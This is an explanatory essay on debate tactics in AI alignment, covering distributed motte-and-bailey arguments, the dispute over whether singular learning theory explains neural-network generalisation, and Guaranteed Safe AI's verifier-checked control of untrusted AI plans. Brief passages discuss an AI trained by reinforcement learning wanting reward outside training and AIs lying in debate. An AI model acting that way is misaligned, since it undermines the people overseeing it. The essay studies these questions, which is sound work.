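# When enthusiasts overstate an AI alignment agenda and its leaders defend only a cautious version

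## What a distributed motte-and-bailey is

A distributed motte-and-bailey is a pattern of debate where some members of a camp make a bold claim, others defend a more cautious one, and the cautious claim lends support to the bold one even though nobody switches between them. The name extends the older term "motte-and-bailey", which describes a single speaker who makes a bold claim, retreats to a cautious one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems act as people intend, critics sometimes make this charge against a whole agenda.

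An agenda here means a research programme with a shared idea of how some kind of work would help make advanced AI safe. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. Like most agendas, debate combines work that researchers can check now, such as experiments and theorems, with claims about systems nobody has built yet. Reasonable people can state those claims strongly or weakly, and no experiment yet settles who is right.

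Much of the argument over such promises happens in forum posts, chiefly on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and its more technical sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe, cites two Alignment Forum posts from early 2025, a Medium article by the researcher Paul Christiano and a research group's blog alongside ordinary papers. One reference list is weak evidence about a field, but it suggests that researchers treat posts as part of the literature. On a forum, a careful technical post can appear next to an excited summary of it, with strangers commenting on both, so a reader can easily mistake the views of several people for those of one person.

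### The castle and the single speaker

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term "motte-and-bailey" in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) for one of five rhetorical manoeuvres he found in postmodernist writing. The name comes from a type of medieval castle with two parts. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, dark, dank and perhaps impregnable. The bailey was the good land around it, protected by a ditch, where people wanted to be. The ditch could stop a few attackers but not a larger force. When a larger force came, the defenders retreated to the tower until the attackers gave up, then returned to the bailey.

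In an argument, the bailey is a claim that its proponent wants people to accept but can defend only weakly. The motte is a claim that the proponent can defend but doesn't much care about. People tend to forget that last condition. If a researcher cares about the cautious claim for its own sake, and would be content if critics accepted only that, then there is no bailey to go back to and the researcher isn't retreating.

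The simplest case needs only one ambiguous sentence, which Shackel calls a Troll's Truism. It has an exciting false reading and a trivial true one, and the false reading borrows credibility from the true one. One of his examples is the title of Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's book *The Social Construction of Reality*, which remarks early on that it means the construction of belief. The title of a machine learning paper can similarly claim more than its limitations section supports. A whole body of beliefs can have the same structure, with dull, defensible doctrines at the centre and exciting, weakly defended ones around them. Since a body of beliefs can have many adherents, the definition doesn't settle whether a critic may fairly criticise those adherents together.

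The term spread through a popular blog, Slate Star Codex, where Scott Alexander (2014) retold the idea with everyday examples in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*. In one example close to AI, people who predict a "singularity" may defend the word as meaning only a time when technology has become too strange to imagine, which is hard to deny. The rest of the time they use it to mean an explosion of machine intelligence, a specific scenario that needs a lot more evidence. According to Alexander, the trick works because people usually argue about vague clouds of ideas rather than particular propositions.

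This invented example shows how it might go for an alignment agenda. Petra leads work on "value anchoring", in which a small, well-studied model corrects a larger one during the larger model's training. In a talk to donors, Petra says that anchoring will keep AI systems on humanity's side however capable they become. At a workshop, a sceptic named Lin asks what happens once the large model learns to fool the small one. Petra replies that the claim was only ever that anchoring cut rule-breaking by a third in three small models. Lin doesn't dispute that. A month later, Petra repeats on a podcast that anchoring will keep AI on humanity's side.

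Because the donor talk, the workshop answer and the podcast all came from Petra, Lin can compare them and ask her which one she believes.

### The same two claims from different people

Now suppose that Petra only ever reports the result on the three small models. Owen, who writes a popular newsletter and has never trained a model, tells readers that anchoring will keep AI on humanity's side. When Lin objects, one of Owen's readers replies with a link to Petra's paper. Lin points out that the paper supports a far smaller claim, and another reader replies that nobody serious claims more than that. To Lin this feels exactly like the podcast episode, but nobody has contradicted themselves, because the strong claim and the cautious one came from different people.

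*Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation*, a forum post that was online by March 2020, sets out the structure with letters. Three people argue for a bailey, β. Four others argue for a motte, µ. Another three argue for β′, which is close to β but not quite the same, and two more argue for µ′, a near neighbour of µ. That makes twelve people and four claims, and the twelve formed their opinions at least somewhat independently. Applied to value anchoring, the claims might look like this:

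| Claim | How many argue for it | An invented version |
|---|---|---|
| β | three | Anchoring will keep AI safe however capable it becomes |
| β′ | three | Anchoring will keep AI safe up to roughly human ability |
| µ | four | Anchoring cut rule-breaking by a third in three small models |
| µ′ | two | Anchoring is promising enough to deserve more funding |

β and β′ are different claims, so an argument against one may not apply to the other. Lin may have a good argument against β, say that a vastly more capable model would see through its small corrector, that leaves β′ untouched. A believer in β′ can then truthfully complain that Lin has attacked a view they don't hold. The cautious claims differ too. µ is a measurement and µ′ is a judgement about money, so somebody could accept either and reject the other. Alexander's remedy for a single speaker was to replace the contested word with the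 actual proposition. According to the post on distributed argumentation, that works among two or three people, but its writer has no remedy for a crowd.

Labeling claims with letters leaves out how people behave when challenged. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, another forum post, sorts people by that behavior. Group A consistently makes and defends a sensible claim. Group B consistently makes and defends a crazy one. Group C makes the crazy claim and consistently retreats to the sensible one when challenged. ("Sensible" and "crazy" are the post's words; a bold claim about an alignment agenda need not be crazy, only harder to defend.) Only group C is doing what Shackel described, but all three groups usually go by the same name. A member of group A who protests that "we have always said the sensible thing" can therefore link to proof, while a critic can link to members of group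 C retreating, and both are right.

Group A's position is even worse because a critic can dismiss the evidence against the accusation. The post imagines a critic who believes that LessWrong's style of rationality means doing an explicit calculation about everything. A defender sends articles that recommend intuition and warn against always using probabilities. The critic answers that those are just the motte. Once someone treats every cautious statement as part of the motte, no number of them can change their mind, no matter how old the statements are. In the comments, the post's writer adds that it is very hard to show that groups A and B exist and that everybody isn't secretly in group C.

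One commenter there defines a motte-and-bailey as a shift made by the same person, within a single work or within several works that are meant to be consistent. On that view, "distributed" is a mistake, and the real error is to hold everyone who carries a label responsible for everything anyone has said under it. The commenter is right about the fallacy and about what Lin may accuse Petra of. But this definition leaves no name for what happened to Lin, who objected to one person's bold claim and was answered with someone else's careful work.

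Sometimes a person seems to be using a motte-and-bailey only because the listener has lost track of who said what. A LessWrong dialogue from May 2023 calls this "Mob and Bailey". Amy asks Bob why he thinks tautologies matter. He answers mildly that they help him organise his thoughts, and grants that people also use them as rhetorical devices. When Amy asks how to protect people who don't understand tautologies, she is told to go soak her head. A moment later comes a reasonable remark that fans of tautologies should be more careful, followed at once by a jibe about idiots who ban what they don't understand. Bob seems to be switching between a moderate position and an aggressive one. The dialogue is then repeated with the speakers correctly labelled, and the two rude lines turn out to be Bella's. Bob was polite throughout and Bella was rude throughout, but Amy had treated them as one person.

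### Four situations that look alike from outside

Lin, reading a thread about value anchoring, might be looking at any of several things.

Members of the group may honestly disagree. Two researchers can work under the same name, read the same experiments and make different forecasts. A reader who treats "the anchoring people" as one person will then find a contradiction that no member of the group believes. The bold researcher's response to pressure is a useful sign. If she argues for the bold statement itself, and perhaps also quarrels in public with her more cautious colleagues, it is hard to see what she has done wrong, even if she is mistaken about AI.

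Loose popularisation happens when someone means to pass on the cautious statement but leaves out its qualifications. Abraham Maslow presented his hierarchy of human needs as somewhat speculative and in need of testing, and he allowed that people sometimes pursue higher needs before they have met the lower ones. The familiar version of the hierarchy omits these doubts. Growth in a movement can make this worse, even if its leaders choose their words perfectly. *mottes and baileys in ai discourse*, a forum post about public arguments over AI risk, observes that if effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) is growing, most people in it at any moment are still learning its ideas, and so are most of the people anyone hears from.

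Experts also write loosely. *authors have a responsibility to communicate clearly* discusses a complaint that a text by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-authors mixed up two claims about an AI trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding it for good attempts. One claim is that the AI gets a high score in training. The other, much more alarming, is that it wants the reward even outside training. The excuse was that the language was sloppy. The post argues that a sloppy claim does as much harm as a wrong one, which seems correct for the reader. But a writer who was merely sloppy, rather than mistaken, should be willing to fix the sentence.

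It is more troublesome when an enthusiast (a follower, populariser, advocate or journalist who presents the agenda to others) answers an objection to the bold statement by citing respected researchers who hold only the cautious one. The argument is roughly "serious academics work on this, so you can't dismiss it", which leaves out what the academics believe. The Mob and Bailey dialogue has a comic example. A university official complains to Bob, vice-president of the Tautology Club, about the club's behaviour. Bob cites one member's spotless record, another's commendation for decorum and a third's seat on the boards of several charities. These facts are true but irrelevant to the conduct of the club president, who had just spray-painted the club slogan onto a professor's chest.

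People who do this often feel they are being fair. When an insider sees a critic attack the group's weakest member, the insider points to a stronger one so that onlookers don't think the weakest is typical. The insider suspects the critic of weak-manning. Unlike a straw man, which is a position nobody holds, a weak man is a position somebody does hold, but the poorest on offer, attacked as if it represented everyone's. Alexander describes weak-manning as the mirror image of motte-and-bailey, because the critic replaces a strong position with a weak one to attack it, while a defender who retreats to the motte replaces a weak position with a strong one to defend it. So the two sides can trade accusations indefinitely, each with some justice. If Lin attacks Owen's newsletter as though it represented all anchoring research, Lin is weak-manning Petra. If Owen answers by citing Petra's paper, Owen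 is borrowing her standing, and both will probably happen in the same thread.

Some advocates knowingly borrow other people's credibility. A commenter under *mottes and baileys in ai discourse* recommends showing two messages side by side on television. The first is that a list of people the audience likes agree superintelligence shouldn't be built, and the second is that a rogue superintelligence might kill everyone. Not everyone on the list agrees with the second message. The commenter thinks it is usually a bad idea to use the audience's attention to explain this, though claiming outright that they do agree would probably be a mistake. The commenter openly calls this kind of thing a mild motte-and-bailey and considers it part of the wisest available path. Such reasoning is rarely written down. The people on the list don't have to cooperate, and may never learn that the second message appeared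 beside their names.

A deliberate division of roles needs cooperation, or at least a tacit understanding. Some members make outrageous claims, others make respectable ones, and the group gains from both while each side can disown the other. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* gives the real example of Finnish political parties' youth organisations, which often make more radical claims than the parent parties would. Some of that is probably intended and some is just younger people being more radical. Outsiders can't tell how much is intended, which suits the parties very well. The post on distributed argumentation even includes a mock exercise in designing such a pair, in which the bold believers and the cautious ones have to gather in the same spaces.

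Outsiders have one rough way to test for this. A commenter on the post with the Finnish example suggests asking the cautious member to write in the group's own channel that the bold claim is false. Someone who agrees in private that it is false, declines to say so in public, and then shares the next bold post on social media gives fair grounds for suspicion. I would not rely on silence alone, though.

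 Researchers also keep quiet because they are busy, or dislike public quarrels, or have never read the newsletter.

### When the label fits

These situations differ mostly in what people intend, which is hard to see, so a usable test has to rest on things a critic can point to. A critic who calls an agenda a "distributed motte-and-bailey" should be able to show four things.

1. There is a real bold speaker. Somebody identifiable made the bold statement, in words the critic can quote. Otherwise the critic has a straw man.
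2. There is a real cautious speaker, a different person, who defends the cautious statement and doesn't also make the bold one. If one person makes both, the ordinary term covers it.
3. The two share a name. They speak for the same agenda, organisation or slogan, so that an audience would naturally take their statements for parts of one position.
4. Support or credit passes from one statement to the other.

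Almost any field with a public following will meet the first three conditions, which show only that different people in the field say different things. The accusation depends on the fourth condition, which needs its own evidence. Credit can flow in either direction between the bold and modest claims, without anyone intending it. An enthusiast might cite a modest paper as proof of a grand promise, or answer an objection to the promise by defending the paper. A grand promise can also bring in money, recruits or political attention for researchers who promised much less.

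In the thread about value anchoring, the fourth condition holds once Owen's reader links to Petra's paper as an answer to Lin. If Owen had answered the objection with his own argument and no one had mentioned the paper, Lin would have found a bold writer and a careful researcher who disagree. A public correction from Petra would also change the situation, but only for the people who read it.

Shackel thought the diagnosis was always fatal to a doctrine, because the doctrine had survived only by moving back and forth between two statements. That doesn't carry over when the statements belong to different people. Petra's result on three small models never depended on Owen's promise, so it still stands. Owen can no longer cite it to support his promise, but Petra loses nothing unless her funding came from his readers.

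## Singular learning theory: popular posts said it explained why neural networks generalise

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over about twenty years. Daniel Murfet, also a mathematician, is one of the main people applying it to AI. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he said his group had spent three or four years asking what they could learn from it about deep learning and, more recently, about alignment.

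In 2023, two LessWrong posts had titles to the effect that SLT explained why neural networks work so well. A critic replied that it didn't, and Murfet largely agreed with the critic, publicly and in detail. The dispute is easier to follow than most because the participants hardly disagreed about the mathematics.

### Why it is odd that neural networks work

A model generalises when it does well on examples that weren't in its training data. Neural networks are often "overparameterised", meaning they have far more parameters than they need to fit that data. Such a model can fit its training data in many ways, most of which don't work on new examples.

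In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels in a training set with random ones and trained standard networks on the result. The networks memorised the random labels perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. They did badly on test data, since random labels contain no pattern to learn. The same kind of network that learns something general from real labels can therefore also fit its training data without doing so. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), concluded that neither the properties of the model family nor the usual techniques against overfitting explain why large networks generalise.

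The usual explanation for why neural networks generalise is that they have an inductive bias towards simple functions, meaning that training tends to find a simple function among all those that fit the data. This doesn't explain where the bias comes from.

### From spare parameters to λ

SLT starts from the fact that different parameter values can produce the same model behaviour. For example, a model might multiply its input by a × b, where a and b are its parameters. If the right multiplier is 6, a and b can be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, 12 and 0.5, or any other pair whose product is 6. The model has two parameters, but only their product affects what it computes. Neural networks have many such redundancies. Swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change the network's output, and if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value.

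The redundancy also varies from place to place. If the right multiplier is 0, the solutions form two straight lines, a = 0 and b = 0, and from the point where they cross it is possible to move along either line. A crossing like this is a singularity, which gives the theory its name.

To measure redundancy, let K(w) be the distance between the truth and the model with parameters w, so that K = 0 means a perfect match. As a small tolerance t shrinks, the volume of parameter space where K is below t shrinks roughly like t^λ. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which the forum posts also call the RLCT, for "real log canonical threshold". A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly. In an ordinary model with d parameters and no redundancy, λ = d/2. In a singular model λ is lower, so 2λ works as an effective number of parameters, which needn't be a whole number.

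One of the two LessWrong posts, by Liam Carroll, gives a one-parameter example, K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴. Both w = −1 and w = 1 fit perfectly, but K is flatter around 1, where λ is 1/4, compared with 1/2 at −1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the acceptable range of w is about 0.005 wide around −1 and about 0.14 wide around 1, a ratio of 28. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, the ratio is about 280.

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior probability for every parameter setting and updates it as data arrive. After n examples, only settings with an error below roughly 1/n keep much probability. As n grows, this limit tightens and the flatter valley takes a growing share of the probability. Watanabe's free energy formula gives each region of parameter space a score of about nL + λ log n, where L is the region's loss, and a lower score means more probability. If two regions are equally accurate, the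 one with lower λ is more probable. With limited data, a slightly wrong region can be more probable than a correct one if its λ is low enough, but accuracy eventually dominates because n grows faster than log n.

The score generalises an older rule, the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which has d/2 in place of λ. Carroll fits polynomials to noisy data from a quadratic curve. The degree-15 polynomial has the lowest loss, but the BIC penalises its extra parameters and gives it 87.22. The quadratic scores best at 62.80, followed by a straight line at 63.09 and a cubic at 64.83. In this example a statistician compares separate models, whereas in a singular model the competition is between simple and complicated regions of the same model and happens without a statistician.

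Murfet put the consequence for generalisation in one line:

G(n) = L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

Here G(n) is the Gibbs generalisation error, the expected error on new data of a parameter setting drawn at random from the updated probabilities after n training examples. L₀ is roughly the loss that no amount of data would remove. λ is the learning coefficient. ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the fit to individual data points varies among the settings that remain plausible after training. In an invented example that ignores ν, an ordinary model with a million parameters has λ = 500,000. With 50,000 training examples, λ/n is 10, which is far too large for useful predictions. If redundancy reduced λ to 500, λ/n would be 0.01.

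So a model can have a huge number of parameters and still generalise. But this derivation uses nothing specific to neural networks, and it holds for any model, good or bad, that meets the assumptions.

### Two posts with bold titles

Jesse Hoogland published *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* on LessWrong in January 2023, while in a training programme for alignment researchers. The post opens with the claim that statistical learning theory is lying to the reader. Hoogland then equates complex singularities with fewer parameters, fewer parameters with simpler functions, and simpler functions with better generalisation. He calls singular learning theory a "non-negotiable prerequisite" for any theory of deep learning.

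Hoogland acknowledges the gaps in the same post. He describes SLT as a promising route to understanding generalisation, a much weaker claim than the one in the title, and notes that theorists were still working through networks with one layer. He even apologises for the clickbait introduction. Near the end, he dismisses the objection that networks with ReLU units (a standard component with a sharp corner) violate the theory's smoothness assumption, writing "Idk man, seems unimportant". He does accept that the theory's "generalization error" isn't quite what machine learning researchers mean by the phrase. His biggest doubt is how Bayesian inference relates to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method actually used to train networks, which adjusts a single parameter setting in small steps to reduce the loss.

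Carroll's *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* followed in June 2023, as part of a series on the theory. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simpler of two equally good explanations. Carroll introduces the generalisation puzzle, cites the random-label work, and says that SLT can help explain why networks "have the capacity to generalise so well". After the derivation he says that this is why neural networks can generalise, then adds "...sort of" on the next line. Nobody had shown that SGD ends up in the regions that a Bayesian learner would favour, and he lists this as a key open problem. In the comments he grants that SGD gets stuck in whichever valley is closer in his two-valley example.

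Readers raised the main objection straight away. One asked whether the theory could predict which activation functions (the rules that set neurons' outputs) would work well. Carroll answered that the posts weren't meant to prove why particular architectures perform better, at least not yet. He responded to the suggestion that the theory bears on convergence but not on generalisation by saying that the Bayesian case was "really quite closed" and the link to SGD open. A later commenter complained that "Bayes generalisation error" isn't generalisation in the normal sense. Carroll replied that the term was Watanabe's, and that it is reasonable to study a Bayesian learner's predictions when asking about generalisation.

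At this stage, the bold and cautious claims were not split between different people. Each author had put a bold title on a careful text, which is closer to Shackel's single ambiguous sentence with an exciting reading and a safe one. The comparison with a motte is imperfect, though, because the safe reading here is a hard theorem rather than a trivial claim, and both authors plainly cared about it for its own sake.

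### The polynomial that prefers the wrong answer

Joar Skalse, who had worked on generalisation a few years earlier, published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* in November 2023. He accepted Watanabe's theorems. He also dismissed the common complaint about SGD, because he thought it behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. What he denied was that a low λ has to mean a simple function, and he built a learning machine with 15 parameters to show it:

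f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

If the machine is given one data point, (1, 1), the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit, and most people would call the constant 1 the simplest. The machine produces x⁴ when θ₁ = 1 and each of the other products contains a zero, which leaves many parameters free. It produces the constant 1 only when five parameters multiply to exactly one. Skalse concluded that x⁴ has the lowest λ and that the machine will tend to learn it rather than a simpler function. The machine satisfies SLT's assumptions just as a neural network does, so those assumptions can't explain why networks generalise.

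The comments under the post quote an earlier version of the formula with the powers in the opposite order, so that the constant had one parameter and x⁴ had five. That version produces a machine that favours the simple answer. Skalse had also first used the data point (0, 0). He corrected the example after Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which function had the lower λ.

The corrected version still contains a mistake. Over a range of inputs, matching any of the five functions requires five correct coefficients. Each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, whether it is a single parameter or a product of several, so λ is 5/2 in every case. The functions differ in their multiplicity, m. Murfet's fuller formula for the volume of nearly perfect settings is c·t^λ·(−log t)^(m−1), where c is a constant, and m is 11 for x⁴ but 7 for the constant function. Close copies of x⁴ therefore take up more of parameter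 space than close copies of the constant function, by a factor that grows as (−log t)⁴. Skalse was right that the machine is biased towards x⁴ but slightly wrong about the reason. More simply, the product of five random numbers between −1 and 1 is usually tiny, so the machine rarely produces a large constant term.

His general argument doesn't depend on that detail. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior and its parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting. SLT's main theorems hold for almost any prior and a very wide range of maps, so they aren't enough to distinguish a good learner from a bad one.

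Hoogland answered that the example was pathological because its symmetries are the same everywhere, whereas neural networks also have local ones. For example, a network might draw a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them is no longer visible and can move along the line without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of these hidden joints, so Hoogland argued that redundancy and simplicity should go together in networks. Carroll also called the example pathological, and expected λ to track Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a function, reasonably well in practice.

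Skalse agreed with both of them. He had cherry-picked the polynomial to make a point, and he thought low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. But that is a fact about networks that someone has to establish separately. The crux was whether SLT establishes the link between λ and simplicity or assumes it.

One commenter argued that data from a small network are easier to learn. If a network with three neurons generates the data and a network with four learns from them, the learner has a spare neuron, and the extra redundancy lowers λ. Skalse wondered whether this just assumes that the network's bias matches the world. The commenter said it assumes only that small networks describe the world well. That assumption is weaker, but it is still about the world.

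Skalse's own explanation had a similar gap. He held that the chance of getting a function f from randomly chosen network parameters falls off roughly as 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) here means Kolmogorov complexity. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues take a related approach, separating the bias that comes from a network's architecture from the structure in the data. Another commenter pointed out that simple mathematics already gives 2^(−K(f)) as an upper bound, up to a constant factor, for any simple parameter-function map, including those of polynomials that generalise badly. Every such map therefore makes very complicated functions unlikely. This bound doesn't explain why neural networks give a reasonable chance to more of the useful simple functions than those polynomials do, and the commenter thought that neither Skalse's account nor SLT explained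 it either.

### What Murfet conceded

Murfet's most useful contribution to the thread was to notice that "the generalisation puzzle" covers two questions. He labelled them (i) and (ii):

- (i) How can an overparameterised model generalise at all, given that rules like the BIC seem to forbid it?
- (ii) Why do neural networks, out of all the overparameterised models there could be, in fact generalise well?

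He thought SLT came close to explaining how neural networks can generalise, but he listed three open questions: whether results for unlimited data apply to real datasets, how Bayesian error relates to the test error of a network trained with SGD, and whether a technical condition on variance holds in the cases people care about.

He wrote that SLT's results were "far from resolving (ii)", the question of why neural networks generalise. An answer would need something specific to neural networks, and SLT had only a few results of that kind, such as values of λ for small tanh networks and bounds for shallow ReLU ones. Nor could anyone say what makes a dataset "natural". He did claim one piece of progress, which was that his formula reduces the question to why networks have low L₀, λ and ν on natural data. That question is sharper, though he said he didn't know much about the answer.

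Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism and that he couldn't have put it better. He added a note to his post directing readers to Murfet's comment.

When they turned to the two popular posts, Murfet began by defending them. In the thread under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he wrote that neural networks do obey Occam's razor, if that means they follow the free energy formula, and that Hoogland's chain of equivalences was correct in context. Skalse asked whether his own polynomial would then obey Occam's razor too. It does in that formal sense, which is a good reason not to offer that sense to a general reader as an explanation.

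But Murfet had already conceded in the same comment that readers of the posts could naturally conclude that SLT offered a profound insight into why neural networks generalise, and that the posts arguably didn't do enough to prevent this. He had met people, at a meeting in Berkeley and elsewhere, who believed that SLT had somehow resolved that question. To the extent that the messaging misled people, he wrote, it did a disservice to the scientific work. For the time being he saw SLT's value in understanding phase transitions, the sudden changes in what a model has learned, and Skalse agreed that it might well help there.

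Murfet's comment is the best evidence in this case that a bold version of SLT was circulating. He had good reason to play the misunderstanding down, but he volunteered it. He didn't say how many people he meant or where they had got the idea. He was also more involved in the messaging than his comment might suggest, since Hoogland's post thanks him for feedback.

Carroll partly defended the title, arguing that it was ambiguous enough and that "Why Neural Networks *can* obey Occam's Razor" would have hidden the main point. Ordinary linear regression can also give a simple answer if its high-order coefficients are set to zero, but its probability doesn't concentrate on that answer as the data increase. He is right that "can" would have left out something true. He also argued that because almost nobody had heard of SLT at the time, it made sense to grab attention first and explain carefully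 afterwards, instead of "caveating the whole topic out of existence". That works for readers who get to the explanation. Skalse thought the vast majority wouldn't go far enough into the mathematics to see what it established, and Murfet's encounters in Berkeley suggest that some hadn't.

A commenter who identified as an SLT proponent suggested that "My Criticism of SLT Proponents" would be a better title for Skalse's post. The commenter pointed out that Watanabe proves precise theorems and makes no claims about deep learning in practice. Another user passed on a comment from the Amsterdam professor Foré, who suggested a table comparing what people want from a theory of deep learning with what SLT currently offers.

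The thread only partly fits the pattern of a distributed motte-and-bailey. It has bold wording, a cautious leader and a shared name, and Murfet's opening defence came close to using the careful mathematics to defend the bold titles. But he went on to say that people believed more than the cautious version, that they were wrong, and that his own side's writing had contributed. In a real retreat, he would have insisted that nobody had ever claimed more. The episode looks much more like loose popularisation by people who knew the limits of their subject.

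### After the thread

Murfet said he would talk to both authors, and that they might add context about the two questions to the posts or the comments, or refer people to Skalse's post. In late August 2026, neither 2023 post had such a note in its body. LessWrong's index page on *Singular Learning Theory* shows 215 points from readers' votes for Hoogland's post, 84 for Skalse's criticism and 31 for Carroll's post, which gives a rough idea of their audiences.

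Researchers have worked on the link between λ and simplicity that Skalse said was missing. Murfet had described λ and Kolmogorov complexity as related but different. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a function from scratch, while λ measures the information needed to improve a parameter setting that is already nearly right. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects λ to data compression through the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. In a singular model λ can be far below d/2, so the model may be compressible much further than its parameter count suggests. This ties λ to one respectable idea of simplicity, but only relative to a given model, and it doesn't show that neural networks are a good choice of model.

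Lucius Bushnaq went further in *From SLT to AIT*, a post from September 2025. AIT is algorithmic information theory, the field that studies Kolmogorov complexity. Standard SLT assumes that training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, so it reveals little about how a model behaves when conditions change, which is what alignment researchers most want to know. Bushnaq derived an upper limit on prediction error that also holds for data unlike the training data. The limit applies to Bayesian learning on neural networks, so the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD that worried Hoogland in 2023 remains.

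Where the theory applies at all is also unsettled. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob asks for which learning problems and at what scales SLT's predictions hold even for a Bayesian learner, and warns against assuming that they hold by default.

Even if somebody proved that λ tracks Kolmogorov complexity in neural networks, they would still have to explain why simple functions are so often the right ones. Skalse admitted in the thread that he was assuming this about the real world and that mathematics couldn't establish it. Two papers make the same point without relying on SLT. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that any predictor someone could actually run has to use a computable measure of description length, so Kolmogorov complexity can't give it an objective preference for simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats a preference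 for simple individual functions as a substantive assumption about which models are good, and reports finding no result that justifies it as classical theory justified choosing simple classes of models.

Simplicity can also hurt generalisation. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark learned features in the order an ideal compressor would select them. With little data, the networks relied on simple but misleading shortcuts, and they moved to more complex features only when there was enough data to justify the extra complexity. Hoogland's chain of reasoning equates simpler functions with those that generalise better, which fails for a network at the shortcut stage.

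As of 2026, the question of why neural networks in particular generalise is still open, but some people still claim that SLT answers it. *Singular Learning Theory*, a February 2026 blog post by Zoltan (2026), calls SLT the cleanest mathematical story that explains why networks don't hopelessly overfit. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, hosts Hoogland's September 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* and gives two summaries of it. One says the theory "seeks to understand and predict" how AI systems learn and generalise, while the other says it "explains why neural networks generalize".

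## Guaranteed Safe AI: some advocates promised proof, others promised safety engineering

Guaranteed Safe AI (GSAI) is a family of proposals in which a powerful AI may act only after a separate program has checked its action against a formal safety rule and a mathematical model of the world. The check relies on formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) brought several older proposals together under this name. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Joar Skalse, who also criticised singular learning theory.

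Some of the boldest wording about GSAI came from scientists who helped found the agenda, whereas the boldest wording about SLT came from people writing introductions to someone else's theory. Loose popularisation therefore can't explain much of the gap between the bold and cautious claims about GSAI.

### A model, a rule and a checker

Suppose an AI plans the flow of power through an electricity grid. The operators can't see how it reasons and don't trust it, so they let it propose plans but not carry them out. A *world model* predicts what each plan would do to the grid. A *safety specification* defines which results are acceptable. It might require the chance of overloading any line in the next hour to stay below 1%. A *verifier* works out whether, according to the model, the plan meets the specification, and issues a certificate that other people can check. If the plan fails verification,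 a simpler backup controller runs the grid instead.

The verifier needs the world model because most safety rules concern outcomes. Without it, the verifier can show that the AI never sends a certain command, but not that the AI's commands never cut power to a hospital.

The verifier doesn't need to understand the AI itself, so one common objection doesn't apply. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, objected that even a small language model has far too many parameters for formal tools to reason about. GSAI's advocates largely agree, and want to check the AI's proposed actions instead.

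Each part can be crude or very demanding. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give. Learned simulators that nobody can inspect rank near the bottom, causal models audited by human experts rank higher, and models formally verified against the laws of physics rank higher still. Their top level for a safety specification would encode everything that humans might want, in all contexts. An engineer could build a modest version for a warehouse now, but nobody knows how to build the most ambitious one.

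The guarantees vary too. Nora Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the seventeen authors, described three grades:

- **A yes-or-no proof** establishes that something never happens, such as two subsystems running at the same time.
- **A sound bound** puts a ceiling on a probability. There might be at most a 1% chance that a subsystem gets hotter than 15°C while it operates. "Sound" means that, according to the model, the true chance can't be higher than the ceiling.
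- **Convergence in the limit** means that the verifier would arrive at a correct bound if it ran for long enough. Its present estimate may be 1%, but it could still have missed some way for the system to fail.

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guarantee in a way that includes all three. But they also grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. They put convergence without a known rate at levels 6 and 7. A system could therefore qualify as "guaranteed safe" on an assurance that they don't consider strong, which few readers would guess from the name.

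### Why a proof about a model isn't a proof about the world

All of these guarantees hold only within the world model. If the model of the grid leaves out ice storms, the proof that a plan is safe remains valid, but an ice storm can still bring down the power lines.

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for this in a simple case. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

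(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the error rate is one in 1,000 per step, a guarantee backed by a perfect proof covering 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of holding in the real world. At one in 100,000, it has about a 99% chance. The error rate has to come from observation, testing and judgement because no proof supplies it, and those are the methods GSAI was supposed to improve on.

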